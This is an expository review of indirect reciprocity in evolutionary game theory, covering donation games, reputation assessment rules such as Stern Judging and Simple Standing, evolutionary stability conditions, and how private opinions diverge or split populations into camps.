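# Evolutionary stability of reputation-based helping when opinions are private

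## The helping game, reputations and the test of stability

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have helped others. Direct reciprocity requires two people to meet repeatedly and return each other's favours. Indirect reciprocity doesn't require a second meeting, because the favour is returned by a third party, often a stranger, who knows the helper only by reputation. In *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, Sigmund (2015) summarises the idea as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours". He finds it even more suspect than direct reciprocity, since it isn't obvious why an outsider should return a favour that someone else received.

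Evolutionary game theory studies which behaviours spread when people copy, or offspring inherit, whatever gives the highest payoff. In indirect reciprocity, people help on the basis of reputation, and the question is whether this behaviour can persist in a large population when a few individuals begin to act or judge differently. Their behaviour spreads if they get higher payoffs than everyone else and dies out if they get lower ones. The outcome depends heavily on whether people agree about who deserves help. Most early models assumed that they do, and gave each person a single reputation that the whole population accepts. The standard definitions and the basic payoff test come from those models.

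### The donation game

Two people are drawn at random from a large population, one as the donor and the other as the recipient. The donor either pays a cost c to give the recipient a benefit b, with b larger than c, or does nothing. Researchers call helping "cooperation" (C) and refusing "defection" (D). The game repeats for many rounds with new random pairs, so everybody is a donor about as often as a recipient.

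Without reputations, refusing to help always earns more than helping. Someone who helps with probability p, in a population whose other members help with probability q, earns bq − cp on average over one turn as donor and one as recipient. The first term depends only on what others do, so a lower p gives a higher payoff whatever q is. With b = 3 and c = 1, each member of a population of helpers earns 2, a lone refuser among them earns 3, and a lone helper among refusers earns −1. Refusers therefore spread until nobody helps and everyone earns 0.

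Reputation changes only q in this sum. If people look at a person's past before deciding whether to help them, that person's q rises or falls with their own p. The remaining questions are whether this link is strong enough for the help received to outweigh the cost of helping, and whether anyone can do better by helping more or less often than the norm requires.

### Acting and judging

A donor decides whom to help, and onlookers then judge the donor. Models represent these two decisions separately.

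An *action rule*, P(X), is the probability that a donor helps a recipient whom the donor considers X, where X is good (G) or bad (B). A *discriminator* has P(G) = 1 and P(B) = 0, and so helps the good and refuses the bad. Two other action rules ignore reputation: ALLC (always help) and ALLD (never help). An *assessment rule*, R(X,A), is the probability that an observer who considers the recipient X judges the donor good after action A. An action rule and an assessment rule together make up a *norm*. The literature also calls this pair a strategy, and Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, use the two words as synonyms. They list four well-known assessment rules:

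| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient, R(G,C) | Donor refuses a good recipient, R(G,D) | Donor helps a bad recipient, R(B,C) | Donor refuses a bad recipient, R(B,D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple Standing (L3) | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern Judging (L6) | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

All four norms treat behaviour towards good recipients the same way but differ on behaviour towards bad ones. Under Image Scoring, the recipient's reputation doesn't matter. Under Simple Standing, neither helping nor refusing a bad recipient counts against the donor, while under Shunning both do. Under Stern Judging, the only correct act is to help a recipient who is good and refuse one who is bad.

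People also make two kinds of error. An *implementation error* turns intended help into a refusal, for instance because the donor lacks the means to help. In most models, intended refusals are always carried out, but Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023), in *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, allow errors in both directions. In an *assessment error*, which occurs with probability μ, the observer records the opposite of the judgement that the rule prescribes. The observer therefore records "good" with probability 1 − μ where the table says "good", and with probability μ where it says "bad". In general, the effective rule is (1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R), and R in all the payoffs refers to this effective rule.

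Without errors, discriminators who all start out good stay good forever. Nobody meets a bad person, so payoffs don't depend on how players would treat one. A small positive μ guarantees that some people have bad reputations at any time. It also makes the long-run state independent of people's initial opinions.

Theorists sort assessment rules by how much an observer has to know. A first-order rule, such as Image Scoring, uses only the donor's action. Second-order rules, such as Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning, also use the recipient's reputation. Third-order rules add the donor's previous reputation, so the same refusal can count differently for a good donor and a bad one. There are 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order ones, excluding rules that use chance. Sigmund observes that many participants in experiments seem content with first-order judgements, perhaps because anything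 more is mentally taxing, and that eBay's rating system was also first-order. This is a difficulty for the theory, in which first-order rules do badly.

### The leading eight

The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, in papers of 2004 and 2006, searched all 256 third-order assessment rules. They paired them with the 16 action rules that a donor can follow by looking at both reputations, the recipient's and their own. That makes 4,096 norms, most of them nonsensical, as Sigmund remarks. Eight can sustain stable cooperation when everyone adopts them and errors are rare, and these have carried the name "leading eight", or L1 to L8, ever since. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, sum up what the eight have in common:

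1. A good donor helps a good recipient and stays good.
2. A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
3. A good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
4. A bad donor helps a good recipient and becomes good again.

These principles don't settle how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, or a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each of these three judgements can be good or bad, which gives eight norms. Whether a bad donor should help a bad recipient then depends on which act restores the donor's good reputation. Only Simple Standing and Stern Judging need no more than second-order information. Under both, a bad person who refuses to help another bad person becomes good, which Sigmund calls odd.

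Image Scoring is missing from the eight because it violates the third principle. The economist Robert Sugden argued in 1986 that a refusal should damage the donor's reputation only if the recipient was in good standing, and the leading eight all include some version of that idea. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) find human behaviour broadly in line with the four principles but call the evidence on justified refusal mixed.

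### What it takes to resist invasion

Call the norm that nearly everyone follows the *resident*, and a rare alternative the *mutant*. Mutants are so rare that they practically never meet one another, so all their payoffs come from dealings with residents. Write p(x→y) for how often an x helps a y. Murase and Hilbe's 2023 paper compares two payoffs:

resident: (b − c) · p(resident→resident)

mutant: b · p(resident→mutant) − c · p(mutant→resident)

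A resident norm is an *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) if the resident payoff is strictly larger than the mutant payoff for every mutant in a stated set.

To count as an ESS, a norm must earn its followers strictly more than any mutant earns. Selection does not remove a mutant that earns exactly as much as the residents, so its share can rise or fall by chance, which theorists call neutral drift. This drift can make it easier for a harmful mutant to spread. In an error-free population of discriminators, for example, everybody is good, so an ALLC mutant behaves like everybody else and earns the same. If ALLC drifts up to a large share, an ALLD mutant then finds plenty of people who will help it whatever it does. The strict requirement also means that no ESS has an action rule that leaves the choice to a coin toss. Tossing a coin is a best reply only when helping and refusing give equal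 payoffs, and in that case donors who always help, or never do, earn just as much.

The phrase "in a stated set" also matters, because every claim of stability is relative to a list of challengers, and a longer list is a harder test. For instance, Image Scoring comfortably resists ALLD but loses to ALLC, so a modeller who tested it only against ALLD would call it stable.

Lists of challengers also differ in the kind of mutant they include. A mutant can *act* differently, by following another action rule, or *judge* differently, by following another assessment rule. Ohtsuki and Iwasa tested only mutants who act differently. This was reasonable under shared opinions because, as Murase and Hilbe explain in the 2023 paper, a few deviant judges have no influence on the reputation that the whole population assigns, so their different judgments change nothing. Sigmund concludes that the stability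 of the leading eight means that no other action rule can invade, but leaves open whether another assessment rule could.

The second kind of mutant matters once each person keeps their own opinions, because discriminators act on those opinions. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki reverse the older design by making everyone, resident or mutant, a discriminator and testing each second-order assessment rule against the other 15. These rules include close stand-ins for the familiar unconditional types. A discriminator who judges everybody good helps nearly always, failing only after an assessment error, and one who judges everybody bad hardly ever helps. "ESS" can therefore refer to quite different tests in two papers, which causes some of the apparent contradictions in this literature.

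### The benchmark: everyone shares one opinion

Under *public assessment*, everyone in the population has the same opinion of any given person at any given time. The usual justification, as Sigmund describes it, is that one observer sees each act and forms a judgement, which everybody else adopts, mistakes included. Shared opinions make the payoffs easy to work out.

The calculation starts from the value of a good name. Compare two people in a population of discriminators who differ only in that one is good and the other bad, and let Δv be the difference in their expected future payoffs. In the next game that either of them plays, they are recipient or donor with equal chance. As a recipient, the good one gets b and the bad one gets nothing, and both keep their reputations. As a donor, each receives a fresh judgement, and second-order rules take no account of what the donor's reputation was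 before, so the difference between them disappears. Therefore

Δv = ½(b + Δv), which gives Δv = b.

A good reputation is worth exactly one act of help more than a bad one, because a person is a recipient once, on average, between consecutive turns as a donor.

Now consider a donor who faces a good recipient. Helping costs c and leads to a good name with probability R(G,C); refusing costs nothing and leads to a good name with probability R(G,D). The same comparison applies to a bad recipient. As Glynatsi and colleagues state the result, a second-order norm with a discriminating action rule is an ESS against other action rules if and only if both of these hold:

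**Helping condition:** b[R(G,C) − R(G,D)] > c

**Refusing condition:** b[R(B,C) − R(B,D)] < c

The helping condition requires that the improvement in a donor's reputation from helping a good person be worth more than the cost of helping. Otherwise donors would do better to refuse even good people, and ALLD could invade. The refusing condition requires that the improvement from helping a bad person be worth less than that cost. Otherwise donors would do better to help everyone, and discriminators would lose out to ALLC.

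In this example, b = 3, c = 1 and μ = 0.02. Where the table of rules has "good" for one act and "bad" for the other, the two probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02. Their difference, 0.96, multiplied by b is 2.88. The right-hand column below uses Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formulas for shared opinions without implementation errors.

| Assessment rule | Helping condition: must exceed 1 | Refusing condition: must be below 1 | ESS? | How often residents help |
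|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 2.88 | 2.88 | no | 50% |
| Simple Standing | 2.88 | 0 | yes | 98% |
| Stern Judging | 2.88 | −2.88 | yes | 98% |
| Shunning | 2.88 | 0 | yes | 50% |

Image Scoring fails because a discriminator who refuses to help a bad person becomes bad for it. In this example an ALLC mutant has a good reputation 98% of the time and earns 3 × 0.98 − 1 = 1.94, while the residents, who help each other only half the time, earn 1. An ALLD mutant earns 0.06. Panchanathan and Boyd, in *A tale of two defectors* (2003), showed that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once errors occur, whereas a strategy based on standing can. They also noted that standing requires observers to know more than the action itself.

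Shunning passes both conditions but still achieves little. A discriminator judged by Shunning takes on the recipient's reputation, becoming good by helping a good recipient and bad by refusing a bad one. Only assessment errors pull the population back towards "good", and they flip reputations equally often in both directions, so half of the population is bad at any time. Image Scoring produces the same 50% in the same way. Implementation errors make Shunning worse: if 2% of actions also go wrong, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's formula puts the share of good people at about a third. Stability therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation. ALLD is also an ESS, because if nobody acts on reputations, a good one is worth nothing and there is no reason to help in order to earn it.

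Simple Standing and Stern Judging keep cooperation high because a discriminator always does what the rule approves, so only a fresh assessment error can give it a bad reputation. Residents earn 1.96 under either rule, but their advantage over an ALLC mutant is larger under Stern Judging. The mutant earns 1.94 under Simple Standing, where it loses only the cost of helping bad people, and 1.88 under Stern Judging, where helping them also gives it a bad reputation.

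The same calculation explains another result in Murase and Hilbe's 2023 paper. They derived every deterministic norm that is both stable and fully cooperative under shared opinions in the limit of rare errors, and found the leading eight plus sixteen others, which they call the "secondary sixteen". Under the leading eight, a good donor who refuses a good recipient saves c, misses out on b until their next turn as donor, and must then help to restore their reputation, so b > c is enough for stability. Under the secondary sixteen, a bad donor refuses a good recipient and still becomes good again. A good donor who refuses a good recipient therefore saves c twice and misses out on b once, so stability requires b > 2c. Murase and Hilbe see this as a general trade-off, in which people lose less by giving up a good reputation when they can regain it more easily, so norms that repair errors quickly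 need a larger benefit to be stable.

### Exact conditions when errors are common

Much of the earlier theory covered only fully cooperative norms, in the limit where error rates approach zero. For public assessment, Glynatsi and colleagues derived a stability condition that holds at any error rate and any level of cooperation. They extended the calculation of Δv to third-order norms, in which a donor's old reputation can affect their new one. The numerator of Δv is the extra help that a good person receives minus the extra cost they bear in giving help, and the denominator shrinks as reputations become harder to change. Multiplying Δv by the amount that helping raises the donor's chance of a good reputation gives the reputational benefit of helping. A norm is an ESS exactly when, for each of the four combinations of donor and recipient reputation, this benefit is above c if the norm calls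 for help and below c if it calls for refusal.

For Simple Standing and Stern Judging the condition collapses to one line:

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε)]

Here μₑ is the rate of implementation errors, and ε is the rate at which onlookers mistake a refusal for help, an error that Glynatsi and colleagues also allow for. With μ = 0.02 and no other errors, b/c must exceed only about 1.04, which is why a ratio of 3 easily passed the test. With all three rates at 10%, the threshold rises to about 1.54. It grows without limit as μ approaches 1/2, where assessments are random.

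The two rules share a threshold, which is a little surprising because many earlier simulations had found Stern Judging to be the most successful of the leading eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that Stern Judging does better because deviants lose more under it. When they set each rule as resident and tried all 15 other action rules against it, the average mutant fell further behind under Stern Judging. L7, a third-order norm also known as Staying, is stable over the widest range of conditions. Under L7, a bad donor who meets a bad recipient remains bad whatever they do, so a bad reputation lasts longer and a good one is worth more.

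They also describe *equalizer* norms, which sit exactly on the boundary. Under an equalizer, helping and refusing give the same payoff in every situation, so every mutant action rule does exactly as well as the residents. Equalizers are therefore open to neutral drift and are not ESSs. The best-known example is Generous Scoring, under which helping always counts as good and a refusal counts as good with probability 1 − c/[(1 − 2μ)b], or about 65% in the running example.

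### From one list to a table of opinions

Under public assessment, a list with one entry per person records all reputations. Under *private assessment*, each observer keeps their own opinions, so the record becomes a square table, the *image matrix*, whose entry in row i and column j is i's opinion of j. Shared opinions are the special case in which all entries within each column are the same.

Opinions are private when each person holds their own, even if everyone sees the same acts. In Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's model, every member of the population watches every act, but opinions still diverge because each observer makes their own assessment errors and judges the donor by their own opinion of the recipient. In other models, fewer people watch each act, but that is a separate assumption from privacy.

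Fujimoto and Ohtsuki illustrate the trouble with three people, who might be called Ana, Ben and Cleo. At first all three think well of each other. Ben helps Ana, and everyone sees it, but Cleo makes an assessment error and puts Ben down as bad. Next, chance makes Cleo the donor and Ben the recipient. Cleo is a discriminator and refuses him. Ana and Ben, who still consider Ben good, see a good person go without help, and under any of the four rules they now judge Cleo bad. Leaving out what people think of themselves, which has no effect on anyone's behaviour in these models, the matrix reads:

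| Observer | Opinion of Ana | Opinion of Ben | Opinion of Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | – | good | bad |
| Ben | good | – | bad |
| Cleo | good | bad | – |

Cleo has lost her good reputation because she has followed her norm exactly since the slip. If the three had shared one opinion, the same mistake would have made Ben bad in everyone's eyes. Under Simple Standing or Stern Judging, Cleo's refusal would then have counted as justified, and Ben could have regained his good reputation by helping someone good on his next turn as donor. With separate opinions, one error has left Ana and Cleo disagreeing about Ben and made both of Cleo's neighbours think badly of her, and each later act can spread the disagreement to further entries.

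## How private opinions drift apart or stay aligned

In a large population, slips like Cleo's happen all the time, and whether they fade or accumulate depends on the assessment rule. At an error rate of 2%, people who all watch the same acts but judge them privately help each other 96% of the time under Simple Standing and only 50% under Stern Judging. When everyone shares one opinion, the figure is 98% under both rules.

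### One act seen by many judges

An image matrix is hard to follow entry by entry, since even a population of 100 holds 9,900 opinions. In *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2022) instead give each person one number, *goodness*, and work out how it changes. A person's goodness is the share of the population that considers them good. As in their 2023 model, discriminators all watch and judge every act, but here they also share one assessment rule.

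Suppose that the recipient has goodness p. The donor is a random member of the population, so the donor considers the recipient good, and helps, with probability p (leaving implementation errors aside). The observers divide in the same proportion. A share p of them judge the donor by the rule's entry for a good recipient, and the remaining 1 − p use the entry for a bad one. The donor's new goodness is therefore

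after helping: p · R(G,C) + (1 − p) · R(B,C)

after refusing: p · R(G,D) + (1 − p) · R(B,D)

These are the helping map and the refusing map (C-map and D-map in the paper). They give the donor's new goodness as a function of the recipient's goodness. The donor's own earlier goodness has no effect, because every observer replaces their old opinion of the donor with a new one, and second-order rules ignore the old one. In a finite population of N people, the donor's new goodness varies randomly around the mapped value with a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/N), or 1.4 percentage points for N = 100 and μ = 0.02.

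Inserting the four familiar rules, with their assessment errors, gives:

| Assessment rule | Donor's goodness after helping | Donor's goodness after refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 1 − μ | μ |
| Simple Standing | 1 − μ | 1 − μ − (1 − 2μ)p |
| Stern Judging | μ + (1 − 2μ)p | 1 − μ − (1 − 2μ)p |
| Shunning | μ + (1 − 2μ)p | μ |

When a cell contains p, observers who disagree about the recipient also disagree about the donor. In the other cells, opinions about the recipient make no difference, and all observers agree about the donor except those who make an error.

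### Stern Judging ends in coin tosses

Both Stern Judging maps contain p. Subtracting one half from each gives

donor's new goodness − ½ = ±(1 − 2μ)(p − ½)

with a plus sign after helping and a minus sign after refusing. Whatever the donor does, the donor's goodness ends up closer to one half than the recipient's was, by a factor of 1 − 2μ. When that donor later becomes a recipient, the next donor's distance from one half is smaller again. At μ = 0.02 the factor is 0.96, so 17 such steps halve the distance, and 100 steps bring a population that began with universal approval to within one percentage point of one half.

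No act moves goodness away from one half, so everyone ends near one half, and a lower error rate μ only delays this. If each person has one turn as donor per unit of time, the average distance from one half shrinks as e^(−2μt). It halves after about 17 turns each when μ is 2%, and after about 350 turns each when μ is 0.1%. Implementation errors don't change the end state, because they only swap one map for the other and both maps shrink the distance equally.

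Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, studied an infinite population in which a share q of people observe each act, each observer errs with probability μ, and intended help fails with probability ε. They wrote one equation for the chance that a random person thinks well of another, and a second for the chance that two random people both think well of a third. The second equation includes terms for the opinions of three observers, which would normally require a further equation, and so on without end, but under Stern Judging those terms cancel. This leaves a quadratic equation, and whenever q < 1 or μ > 0, its only meaningful solution is that a random person thinks well of another with probability one half. If everybody sees every act and nobody misjudges, that probability jumps to 1/(1 + ε), which is close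 to full cooperation when ε is small. The success of Stern Judging under shared opinions is therefore no guide to how it performs when opinions are private, even if errors are extremely rare.

Uchida and Sasaki also simulated the collapse among 100 people who all began with good reputations, with q = 0.99 and μ = 0.01. After 50 acts, the image matrix showed clean stripes because nearly everyone held the same opinion of any given person. After 5,000 acts, it looked like noise. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a mechanism for repairing disagreements. If two observers disagree about a recipient, Stern Judging makes them disagree about the donor too, whether the donor helps or refuses. They can return to agreement only if another error happens to realign their opinions.

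Under Stern Judging, the goodness maps put each individual at one half. This rules out a population in which everyone likes the same half of the people and dislikes the other half, which would also average one half. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki calculate that individuals scatter around one half with variance 1/(4N), the same as the proportion of heads in N fair coin tosses.

In their 2023 paper on invasion, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki extended the calculation to all 16 second-order rules and found three others that end in the same state. Under all four rules, the recipient's reputation decides how the donor is judged, both after helping and after refusing. One of the other three gives the donor the recipient's reputation, whatever the donor did. Observers can agree again only if the rule judges at least one action the same way for every recipient.

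### Simple Standing contains its errors

Under Simple Standing, a donor who helps gets goodness 1 − μ, whatever people think of the recipient. If Ana helps Ben, observers who disagree about Ben will all approve of Ana, so their disagreement doesn't spread to her. Ben can also end the disagreement about himself by helping anyone on his next turn as donor. Disagreement about a recipient spreads to the donor only when the donor refuses to help, which is rare among people with good reputations.

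The long-run distribution follows from applying the maps repeatedly. Class 1 contains everyone whose last act was to help, and its members have goodness 1 − μ. A donor who refuses a class 1 recipient enters class 2, and setting p = 1 − μ in the refusing map gives that donor a goodness of 2μ(1 − μ), or about 2μ. A donor who refuses a class 2 recipient enters class 3. Nearly all observers consider that refusal justified, so the map gives about 1 − 3μ. Goodness continues to alternate between high and low in later classes, with class 4 near 4μ and class 5 near 1 − 5μ, and slowly approaches one half.

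The sizes of the classes come from the same chain. A donor refuses a class 1 recipient only if the donor belongs to the share μ who hold a mistaken bad opinion, so class 2 is μ times as large as class 1. Almost everyone refuses a class 2 recipient, so class 3 is nearly as large as class 2. To enter class 4, a donor must refuse somebody with a goodness of about 1 − 3μ, which happens with probability 3μ, so that class has a share of only about 3μ². Ignoring terms in μ², the shares are 1 − 2μ, μ and μ. At μ = 0.02 the full formulas give:

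| Class | Last act as donor | Goodness | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | helped | 0.98 | 96.0% |
| 2 | refused someone in class 1 | 0.04 | 1.9% |
| 3 | refused someone in class 2 | 0.94 | 1.8% |
| 4 and above | refused someone in class 3 or above | various | 0.2% |

Cleo, who refused a well-regarded Ben because of her own slip, is a typical member of class 2. On her next turn as donor, she will most likely meet someone she considers good, help them, and return to class 1.

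Class 1 consists of exactly those people whose last act was to help, so its share is also the rate of helping. Private judgement thus doubles the shortfall from full cooperation, from μ to about 2μ, but doesn't increase it further. If implementation errors also occur, class 2 also includes donors who meant to help and failed.

Simple Standing approves of every act that Stern Judging approves of, and one more, yet unexpectedly a few people have far lower goodness under Simple Standing than anybody has under Stern Judging. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki explain that the rule's leniency causes this by creating a large majority with excellent reputations, so anyone who refuses to help a member of that majority draws almost universal disapproval. Their formulas closely matched simulations of 500 people in which 10% of actions and 10% of judgements went wrong, so this result doesn't depend on errors being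 rare.

### Measuring agreement

Average goodness, written h, is the chance that a random person considers another random person good. Among discriminators, it equals the rate of helping. It doesn't measure how much people agree about whom to help, so Murase and Hilbe add two probabilities. For two random observers, Ana and Cleo, and a random person, Ben, h_G is the chance that Ana considers Ben good if Cleo does, and h_B is the chance that Ana considers Ben good if Cleo considers him bad. When opinions are shared, h_G = 1 and h_B = 0, but when they are independent, both equal h because knowing Cleo's opinion doesn't help predict Ana's.

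The three numbers are linked. The chance that Cleo considers Ben good while Ana considers him bad is h(1 − h_G). The chance of the reverse is (1 − h)h_B. Since the two observers are interchangeable, these chances must be equal:

h(1 − h_G) = (1 − h)h_B

Two observers disagree with a total probability of twice this amount. Anyone who knows h and h_G can therefore work out the rest.

Both can be read off the distribution of goodness. If Ben has goodness g, a random observer considers him good with probability g, and two random observers both do so with probability g². Averaged over everyone who might be in Ben's place, this second probability is h · h_G. In a large population, then,

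h_G = ⟨g²⟩ / ⟨g⟩ = h + Var(g)/h

where the angle brackets denote averages over the population and Var(g) is the variance of goodness. (Murase and Hilbe also give a version for small populations, which allows for the fact that the two observers must be different people.) The right-hand form shows what it takes for agreement to exceed chance: some people must have higher goodness than others. If everyone has the same goodness, the variance is zero and h_G = h.

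Krellner and Han (2023), in *We both think you did wrong*, illustrate the point with populations that share the same average reputation. In each of the following three, 60% of all opinions are good:

| Distribution of goodness | h | h_G | h_B | Chance that two observers agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52% |
| 60% of people at 0.8, 40% at 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 64% |
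| 60% of people at 1, 40% at 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A discriminator helps equally often in all three rows. In the top row, a donor who refuses to help somebody can guess what the onlookers think of that person no better than by flipping a coin weighted 60:40, whereas in the bottom row the donor knows for certain.

The four rules differ in the same way. With μ = 0.02, everyone watching and no implementation errors, the goodness distributions give these values:

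| Assessment rule | h with shared opinions | h with private opinions | h_G | h_B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Simple Standing | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Stern Judging | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shunning | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Image Scoring and Stern Judging have the same h, but observers agree almost perfectly under Image Scoring and no more often than chance under Stern Judging. Image Scoring works as well with private opinions as with public ones, because observers ignore their opinion of the recipient when they judge a donor. Under this rule, the half of the population that helped on their last turn have a goodness of 0.98, and the half that refused have a goodness of 0.02.

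Shunning fares worst. Its refusing map gives every refuser goodness μ, and a donor who helps somebody of low goodness ends up with hardly more. Two observers still agree 96% of the time, but only because nearly everyone considers nearly everyone bad. Chance alone would produce that much agreement with so few good opinions, so raw agreement can mislead and h_G needs to be compared with h.

Under Simple Standing, observers agree almost perfectly about good people, but the value of h_B means that when one observer considers someone bad, another considers the same person good about half the time. About half of the bad opinions are stray errors about members of class 1, and most of the rest concern members of class 2, whom almost everyone considers bad. A donor who refuses someone as bad therefore has only about an even chance that a given onlooker shares that opinion.

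### When fewer people watch

No one observes every act, so it matters how quickly agreement falls as fewer people observe each one. The goodness maps in the form above can't show this, because people who miss an act keep their old opinion of the donor, which makes the donor's new goodness depend partly on their earlier goodness. Krellner and Han simulated a much wider range of norms. For each of the four combinations of action and recipient, an observer can approve of the act, disapprove of it or leave the old opinion unchanged. That makes 81 assessment rules, which combine with four action rules to give 324 norms. Many of these differ only in which label means "good". Removing such duplicates leaves 171 norms, of which 81 prescribe conditional helping.

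Each population had 100 members who used the same norm and began with random opinions. Krellner and Han compared how often two observers agreed with the level expected by chance, h² + (1 − h)², and counted agreement as clearly higher if it exceeded that level by at least 0.05. When everyone watched, 25.2% of the results for conditional helpers met this threshold. In some of them, agreement was nearly complete where chance would have given 50%. Populations of unconditional helpers or refusers showed practically no agreement beyond chance. These results show that people who judge privately can still largely agree. However, the catalogue includes many odd norms and some very high error rates, so the 25.2% is a poor guide to how common agreement is among norms that people might plausibly use.

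As the variance formula suggests, this is because agreement can exceed chance only when people in a population have different levels of goodness, even though they all follow the same norm. Among conditional helpers, luck can create these differences. One donor meets a recipient he considers good, helps and wins approval, while another meets someone he considers bad, refuses and loses approval. Unconditional helpers all do the same thing, so their reputations stay close together. Krellner and Han note that agreement also comes with short-term inequality, which evens out over many rounds but could hurt people who need a minimum income in every period.

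Krellner and Han then let 75%, 50% or 25% of the population observe each act, and finally a single person. Agreement fell steadily and reached the chance level with one observer. A short calculation shows why. Two observers tend to agree about Ben if both formed their opinion from the same act of his. Suppose that each person sees any given act with probability q and that every act seen replaces the old opinion. The latest act that at least one of the two saw was then seen by both with probability

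q² / [1 − (1 − q)²] = q / (2 − q)

The proportion of shared evidence is 100% when everyone watches, 60% for q = 0.75, a third for q = 0.5 and a seventh for q = 0.25. Halving a full audience therefore removes two thirds of the shared evidence. With one observer per act, the proportion is zero because each person's opinion of Ben rests on a different episode.

People can also help less when they agree less. In simulations by Murase and Hilbe with 100 people and μ = 0.02, members of a Simple Standing population helped 96% of the time when everyone watched each act and 87.5% when only one person did.

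Krellner and Han predicted such results without simulation by replacing the full distribution of goodness with two groups, a "lucky" one with above-average reputations and an "unlucky" one with below-average reputations. The model needs only h and the gap between the groups, and it works for any share of observers. For audiences of 25% or more, its typical error was 0.003 on scales that run from 0 to 1. With a single observer, 72% of predictions came within 0.01 of the simulated values, compared with more than 92% for the larger audiences. Two numbers are therefore usually enough to predict average behaviour closely, even though Fujimoto and Ohtsuki found infinitely many classes under Simple Standing.

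### Opposed camps when errors almost vanish

Under Stern Judging, opinions can form a more orderly pattern than noise if judgements are almost free of error. At μ = 0, the factor 1 − 2μ equals 1, so errors no longer blur disagreements. When a donor helps, each observer's opinion of the donor becomes the same as their opinion of the recipient, so the donor's column in the image matrix becomes a copy of the recipient's. When a donor refuses, the donor's column becomes a copy with good and bad exchanged.

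Each act overwrites one column with a version of another, so the original columns disappear one by one. Eventually every column is either a copy of a single surviving column or the same column with "good" and "bad" swapped. Observers with "good" in the surviving column form one side, and those with "bad" form the other. Once everybody has acted again, all members of each side think well of their own side and badly of the other. Oishi, Shimada and Ito (2012) proved in *Group Formation through Indirect Reciprocity* that certain norms split a population in this way even if it has no groups to begin with. If a share s of the opinions are good at the start, the two sides contain shares s and 1 − s of the population, because the surviving column had that mixture of entries.

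The result matches an older idea in social psychology, Fritz Heider's balance theory, in which a friend's friend is a friend and an enemy's enemy is a friend. Only one large camp or two hostile ones can satisfy both rules. *Exact Cluster Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity in Complete Graphs* (2024) proves that, among the leading eight, only Stern Judging and L4 have balanced states as their resting states. It also proves that Stern Judging almost always leads to two hostile camps as the population grows. *Controlling sternness in judging a good person who helps the bad* (2025) adds that the camps are almost equal in size, like the numbers of heads and tails in a series of coin tosses.

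Equal camps are consistent with the shares s and 1 − s if errors occur but are very rare. An error changes one observer's entry in one column. Later acts usually overwrite that column, but occasionally columns derived from it fill the whole matrix, and that observer has then changed sides. Stern Judging favours no division over any other, so after many such changes each person is equally likely to be on either side. Universal goodwill is one of 2^(N−1) possible divisions, so large populations almost never settle there.

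When there are two equal camps, half the population considers each person good. In a large population, h and h_G are therefore both one half, just as they are when opinions are pure noise. These averages don't distinguish the two cases, although the image matrices look quite different.

Judging, a third-order rule closely related to Stern Judging, can produce more than two camps. Under this rule, a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient stays bad, so having a common enemy no longer makes two people friends. In *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025) show that Judging's resting states satisfy a weaker form of balance, which permits several mutually hostile groups. They remark that the rule tends to create enemies rather than friends. In *Instability of group formation through indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Isagozawa, Shirakura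 and Tanabe (2018) found many exclusive groups in error-free simulations of the same rule. When few opinions were good at the start, small groups far outnumbered large ones.

Isagozawa and colleagues also tested how well the two camps under Stern Judging withstand disturbance. They compared their results with a 2010 paper by Uchida, which had concluded that private information makes the rule collapse. In their simulations with 100 people, each act seen by 99% of them and no implementation errors, two imperfect camps still emerged from random opinions. In populations of 200 and 400, even smaller gaps in observation prevented this. Camps that already existed survived incomplete observation because every new judgement confirmed the old ones.

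Failed help had a milder effect when everyone was watching. All observers see the same refusal and reverse their opinion of the donor, so no new disagreement arises within a camp. The donor's own camp now considers them bad, and the other camp considers them good. The separation between the camps weakened in proportion to the rate of failed help, regardless of population size. When Isagozawa and colleagues combined failed help with incomplete observation, even camps that they had set up in advance lost their protection.

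Private assessment errors, which those simulations left out, are more damaging because they alter single entries. For one column to take over the matrix, each person needs a number of turns as donor that grows in proportion to N. At each turn, errors change a share μ of the entries in the new copy. Roughly, the copies stay recognisable only if μN is well below 1, so most acts must be judged correctly by everyone. At an error rate of 2% in a population of 100, an average of two observers misjudge each act, which is too many for clear camps to form.

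## Why conditional helping is not stable when opinions are independent

When only one person sees each act, a setting called *solitary observation*, opinions are independent. Murase and Hilbe (2024) proved that no norm under which help depends on reputation is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in this setting. Some mutant always earns at least as much as the residents, and usually either always helping (ALLC) or never helping (ALLD) earns strictly more.

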